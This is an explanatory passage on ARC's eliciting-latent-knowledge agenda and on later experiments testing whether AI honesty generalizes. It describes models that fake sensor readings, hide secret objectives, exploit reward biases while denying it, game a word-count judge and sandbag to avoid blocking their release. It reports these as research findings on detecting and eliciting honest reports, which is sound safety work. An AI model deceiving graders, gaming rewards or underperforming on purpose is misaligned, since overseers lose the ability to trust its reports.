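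Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable. Events that people cannot understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people can understand. For example, the machines might slightly bias events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. Each event looks random in human terms, but the bias toward paperclips does not, and an honest system that understood the bias could report it. If the system knew about the machines but could not foresee their effects decades later, it could hardly be using them to bring about those effects. If it could foresee the effects, people could ask about them without understanding the machines. People could learn about the machines later, as long as they stayed safe, kept their options open and went on thinking clearly.

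This reasoning assumes that the system honestly reports the consequences that humans can understand, and a system that uses HumanAnswer would not. If the machines hack the cameras, it reports that people are safe and thinking clearly as long as the video looks that way. Optimization makes this worse, because a fake video can show better security than any real defense could achieve. A system that searches for plans that look secure will therefore tend to find ones that corrupt the sensors. Christiano therefore thought that only the problem of corrupted observations had to be solved, which is much more concrete than the problem of explaining alien concepts.

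Mark Xu spent a week on this problem with Christiano and described a miniature version of it in *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Xu's imagined AI models every cell, but his human sees only how many cells are on in each block of 10⁷ by 10⁷, once every 10⁸ steps. From these counts the human distinguishes stable regions, churning "soup" and small moving patterns called gliders. The human builds thick, stable walls to protect a glider. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that the wall still looks stable but the adversary can reach the glider through it. An AI that answers from the counts reports an intact wall, although its own model represents the soup.

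### Looking for a better translation

Christiano's most intuitive idea was to require continuity. In a series of camera hacks, each slightly less visible than the one before, the intended correspondence classifies all of them as hacks. Translation through the video does so only while the hack is visible, then switches to reporting a real cat. A trainer might penalize that jump, or require the translation to be consistent with changes that people can describe, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. But the trainer would first have to know how the AI's model represents "slightly to the left", and Christiano could not see how to learn that without going through the video again.

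Xu found a related problem with requiring a translation to be consistent over time. Under this requirement, translating a situation and then predicting what follows must give the same result as predicting first and then translating. A translation that turns everything into an empty grid satisfies this perfectly, because an empty grid stays empty.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) raises a harder problem for continuity. Sam Marks won a prize in the center's early 2022 contest for proposing to require continuous answers. The center's reviewers replied that an AI might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" would barely change the list but would greatly change the world it describes, so honest answers would change abruptly too. The reviewers knew of no definition of continuity that avoids this problem and still favors honesty.

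Another possibility is to have AI assistants design ever more elaborate sensors, which might make predicting everything that people observe more complicated than specifying c. But people would have to ask the assistants how the readings relate to reality, which is the kind of question they were already trying to get answered. The assistants might also run out of ideas for sensors other than smaller and smaller cameras. Christiano suspected that this approach would either succeed completely, because no attacker could fool the sensors, or give honesty only a modest fixed advantage. He also found it odd to build physical instruments to extract information the model already has.

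Other ideas changed how the system represents c. People understand S, so perhaps they could inspect part of the correspondence directly. The system could also relate both models to some underlying real world instead of to the video. Or the learner could specify c before the parts of both models that deal with observations, when the shortcut through the video was not yet available. Christiano considered all of these vaguely plausible but could not turn any into an algorithm.

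Changing the scoring to penalize uncertainty looked promising because it would favor IntendedAnswer. HumanAnswer tends to be less certain, since it considers every trajectory that fits the video. But as Christiano pointed out in a comment, a system could instead state whatever beliefs it predicts will score best, and that policy is about as simple as HumanAnswer.

### The report on eliciting latent knowledge

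The December 2021 report superseded the third essay. Christiano and colleagues kept the two ways of answering but renamed IntendedAnswer the "direct translator" and HumanAnswer the "human simulator". They called the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification", an ontology being the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world. They also replaced the cat example with a diamond in a vault. An AI chooses complicated plans to prevent theft, but some plans only make the camera show a diamond. The report still focused on plain facts, such as whether the diamond is still there.

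The argument about complexity became more general. The size of the human simulator depends on the human world model, but the direct translator can grow with the AI's model, for instance if that model describes atoms or fields instead of objects. For a large enough AI model, a penalty on complexity therefore favors the human simulator, even if the system answers only one narrow kind of question. Penalizing computation time looked more promising in the report, because a human simulator has to do extra inference. This fails if the human inferences needed in training are easy, but the report left open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could make them hard enough. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

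In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way to avoid specifying the correspondence. Researchers would explain why the model normally predicts a diamond on camera, then check whether that explanation holds for a new plan. By 2024 the center had stopped pursuing most of the report's approaches, according to its overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

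In 2025 and 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked mainly on an earlier step: estimating how a network behaves by analyzing its weights instead of running it on samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, reports an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that such estimates miss, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to account for it in even one nontrivial case. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now, and the researcher doubted that anyone there could spell out how it would work. ARC still presents this research as the most promising approach to the agenda in the 2021 report. Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'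 labor obsolete.

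## Testing whether honesty carries over to questions people cannot check

In his fourth essay, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano argues that researchers could already measure in 2021 whether a model rewarded for honest answers only where people can check them stays honest on other questions. He proposed testing this with questions that some people can grade, and keeping their grades out of training. He knew of nobody planning such an experiment and was happy for anyone to take it up.

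### The translation experiment

The experiment starts with a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, that has learned to predict both English and French text but has not been trained on a large set of translations. It can write English, and it has learned a lot about what French sentences mean because meaning helps it predict the next word. The experimenters want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They divide the questions into grammar (why would "tu vas" be an error here?), definitions (what does this word mean here?) and tone (does the speaker seem angry or sad?).

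The experimenters then act as if they knew no French. They can check grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but they have no way to check tone. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and definitions accurately, but don't train it on questions about tone. Afterwards, bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone.

Christiano drew this as a grid, where a tick means that training selects for using the knowledge in that way. The grid idea came from a talk in which John Schulman suggested that models might generalize more easily if they only have to complete such a grid.

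| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

The top row shows how this experiment differs from most research on generalization, which tests whether a model's abilities carry over to a new domain. Here the model still uses tone to predict French, so the experiment tests whether its habit of reporting what it knows also carries over.

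The middle row reflects Christiano's guess that training for accuracy on two categories would not be enough. People who can't judge the tone of a French sentence still know what kind of answer they want. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", they can reject the reply as the wrong kind of answer. A reply that points to a particular word as a sign of sadness is the right kind, whether or not it is true. Trainers can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same construction in several sentences and penalize contradictions. Models that pass these checks either tell the truth or make things up convincingly. Since they also have to be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest thing to learn.

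To measure success, Christiano recommended picking one category of question, such as tone, and comparing a model trained on it with a model that was not. He advised against comparing accuracy on tone with accuracy on grammar, because one may be harder. A commenter objected that training on tone also teaches the model new facts about tone and what people mean by the word, so some of the gap between the two models would reflect missing knowledge. The commenter expected a result like 10% coherent but wrong answers with direct training and 17% without it, and asked how to interpret that. Christiano would tentatively call it a negative result. He also wanted to know whether the gap shrinks with stricter checks and larger models.

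He doubted that these three categories were the best choice. Experimenters could instead train on German and Spanish and test on French, train on sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and test on college-level ones, or train on fiction and news and test on informal dialogue. He wanted only about three to five categories. Networks usually generalize better from a thousand similar categories, but he expected the real problem to involve only a few large jumps: from questions people answer quickly, to ones that need careful thought, to ones where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, to ones people never get right.

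Christiano's biggest concern was that the French test might be too easy. The internet contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones, so a model could give honest answers because they resemble text in its training data. Such text would not exist for facts no human knows. He suggested moving to other domains, such as a model that plays Go and answers questions like "Is this group alive or dead?", or one that plays StarCraft but was never trained on text about it. A comment under the essay describes a version without human text. A network learns to estimate the shortest distance between two points in graphs of many sizes, then learns to report the distances to points along the path, but only for small graphs. The test is whether its reports stay correct for large graphs.

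### Two forecasts

Christiano gave a strong positive result on the translation task a probability of about 50%. In *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, Uesato put the probability of a negative result above 80%. The numbers depend partly on what counts as negative. Uesato expected the model to do well enough on tone to impress many people, but also to give plausible but incorrect answers more often than a directly trained model. He would count that as failure, since the model was supposed to have the knowledge already. Christiano also set a high standard, that an approach meant to work with arbitrarily capable systems should produce answers that reflect everything the system knows.

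They disagreed more deeply about the plausibility checks. Uesato thought that optimizing for plausibility would only make answers plausible, and that the checks would make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that each stricter check rules out more of the many bad ways to answer questions. He pictured a few isolated policies remaining, one of them honest, and asked which would be easiest to learn. Uesato did not think the remaining policies would be isolated, because the checks would pass a completely honest policy, a coherent policy that is often wrong, and policies at every level of accuracy in between.

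Christiano answered that staying coherent under many checks takes a lot of work and requires understanding what the words mean to people. Uesato agreed that the checks could teach a model what a question about tone means. But he thought plausibility training had less than a 1% chance of working without help from the other categories, citing past cases where models exploited flaws in their scoring. Christiano objected that nobody had really tried, for example by asking several questions about the same text and checking that the answers agree. Uesato accepted this objection.

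Uesato's argument is more convincing for single answers, since one false claim about tone can be as coherent as a true one. Christiano's point becomes stronger when answers constrain one another. If several simpler answers are correct and together determine the answer to another question, only a correct answer to that question will pass a consistency check. Uesato replied that this rarely happens in practice, because the simpler answers are usually consistent with more than one conclusion.

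Christiano and Uesato agreed that a failure in the experiment would count against optimism about generalization, the hope that good answers on checkable questions carry over to the rest. It would not affect what Uesato called optimism about scalable oversight, the hope that AI systems can help people check hard answers, for instance by summarizing the arguments on both sides or guiding them through simpler questions. On that view, few important questions would depend on generalization. Christiano doubted that such help would always be enough. He was also skeptical of anyone who accepted a failure in current models but expected future ones to succeed just because they are smarter. The experiment already uses knowledge the model has, so greater ability does not obviously fix the problem.

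### Holding out kinds of dishonesty

Two 2023 projects studied related questions. Clymer and colleagues used their GENIES benchmark to test whether reward models, which score answers during training, generalize to new kinds of data. They found that reward models often do not learn to judge whether an answer follows the instructions. OpenAI researchers studying weak-to-strong generalization trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model but did worse than a model trained on correct labels. Later studies are closer to Christiano's question because they train models to report on themselves.

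In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues used almost the same split as Christiano's. They got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings, for example by threatening them or giving them a role to play. They then trained Google's Gemma-3 models to say whether a response was a lie, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained to recognize one false denial of ability also recognized deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Surface similarity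 between the training and test lies predicted success better than whether they were the same kind of lie.

For factual lies, the researchers had good evidence that the model knew the truth, because they first asked each question neutrally and recorded its answer. They were less sure in other cases. A model that picks an answer because of a hidden cue, then explains it differently, may have no access to the real reason. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, it changed about a quarter of them. Many of these lies would probably not have fooled people, since prompts that asked about the assistant from an outsider's perspective worked better than asking "did you lie?". The experiment therefore tests whether honesty carries over from one category to another, but it doesn't test questions that people cannot check.

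Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got a much better result on what looks like a larger jump from training to testing. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 high-school questions. Each appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and the model learned to say honestly whether its answer had been true. They then gave it long tasks with a secret objective and orders not to reveal it. In one, the model was a tutoring assistant that also had to get the user's email address. When asked afterwards, the trained model almost always admitted to having a secret objective, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. A score of 1 would mean that it admitted to every secret objective and never falsely claimed to have one.

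Here the model had the answer, because its secret objective was written in its instructions. Questions about secret objectives were also new to it, since the training data contained only errors of fact. The researchers chose objectives that a monitoring model would have trouble noticing, so an observer without the instructions could easily have missed them. But the model only had to repeat text in front of it, which is much easier than translating an internal representation into words. Training also made the model less obedient in general. When its instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubted that this was the main cause of the confessions, but their tasks can't fully separate honesty from ignoring an order to keep quiet.

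*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, February 2026) instead tested a case where the knowledge was in the model's weights. It used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its scoring and to deny doing so. One such bias rewarded mentioning a country's population for no reason. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights, switched on only after the model had answered, and trained them to review the answer honestly. In the most relevant version, they left out all four topics related to exploiting the scoring and trained on seven others, such as invented statistics and attempts to gain influence. With these weights on, the model caught 96.3% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.6% of the clean ones. Without them, it never admitted to exploiting a bias.

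An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the same answers without knowing about the biases, caught 46.1%, so outside graders would have missed many of these answers but not all. That comparison does not isolate hidden knowledge, because the ordinary model also lacked the training in how to review. The written reviews are better evidence because they often named the particular bias behind an answer, which a reader could hardly guess. This is probably the best example so far of a model reporting trained-in knowledge on a topic that researchers held out. According to Dietz and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 work on honesty fine-tuning similarly found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat can also improve its reports about itself.

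Other methods for eliciting reports have been less dependable. An introspection adapter is a set of extra weights that researchers train on many models with known hidden behaviors, then attach to a new model to make it describe its own hidden behaviors. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven different hidden behaviors. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. Where it was near zero, more than 95% of the reports described the wrong behavior. The models clearly acted on what they had learned, but that does not show that they could describe it. Each behavior appeared only under a particular trigger, such as a rare string of text, so someone reading ordinary conversations could have believed a false report.

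Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they investigate, using that model's own training data. The adapters produced some correct reports for all seven behaviors and about half as many invented ones. This method is more useful for auditing, but it tests generalization less well because each adapter learns from the same data that taught the model its hidden behavior.

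### When a wrong answer would please the grader

None of these failures shows that a model learned the instrumental policy of saying whatever scores well. Christiano did not expect that policy in models like GPT-3 and thought more ordinary failures would come first. The successes don't rule out the policy either, because most of these experiments trained models on correct labels, which fit imitation and honesty equally well. Distinguishing imitation from honesty requires questions where the grader would be wrong and the model could know it.

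Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built a similar test from grade-school math problems. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The researchers tried to use Llama 3.1 8B to identify the correct solution without any answers to these problems. Some of their methods trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which number is larger. Others looked for a rule that gives opposite verdicts on contradictory statements. One method combined the two approaches, much as Christiano had proposed combining accuracy training with coherence checks.

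Adding the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. In another test, on political statements, the results of nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even when the prompt was about the facts. Combining methods helped only sometimes. This supports Uesato's worry, because "what this character believes" can be just as consistent a rule as "what is true". The labeled data left out the hard problems, and probes trained with correct labels showed how much better a method could do. But the problems were grade-school math, which people can easily check. The failure was also in the researchers' methods for reading the model, so it does not show that the model had learned to tell people what they believe.

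Li and colleagues tested a different mismatch by training GPT-4.1 to make admissions about hard questions it always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The model's honesty about secret objectives mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted what it apparently believed, and much of that honesty returned when they matched its mistaken belief instead. Christiano had worried about the reverse case, in which the model is right and the labels are wrong, but in both cases training rewards the model for contradicting what it believes. The result fits his view that such labels do damage, but it doesn't show what the model learned in place of honesty.

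OpenAI tested a grader that the model could fool. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to answer a request and then write a confession about how well it followed the instructions. Its reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and confessing does not reduce its reward for the answer. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the AI judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on, but the accuracy of the confessions, which were trained with the same judge, rose to nearly 100%.

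The model had at least some idea that it was cheating, since in one example it noted in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact. But this experiment used the same kind of task for training and testing. In separate tests on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, training generally made the model more likely to admit that it had broken a rule. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid crossing a threshold that would block its release.

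Barak and colleagues explain the word-count result by how hard it is to lie compared with confessing. Suppose a false confession fools the judge half the time. Honesty then earns more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, and a miscounted sentence is easy to verify once someone points it out. Answers to the questions that worried Christiano may not be so easy to verify. If a model reports that someone has hacked a camera so well that the video looks normal, the judge may be unable to confirm it. To use invented figures, if the judge accepted that report 40% of the time and a false "all clear" 50% of the time, the same training would reward the false answer more.
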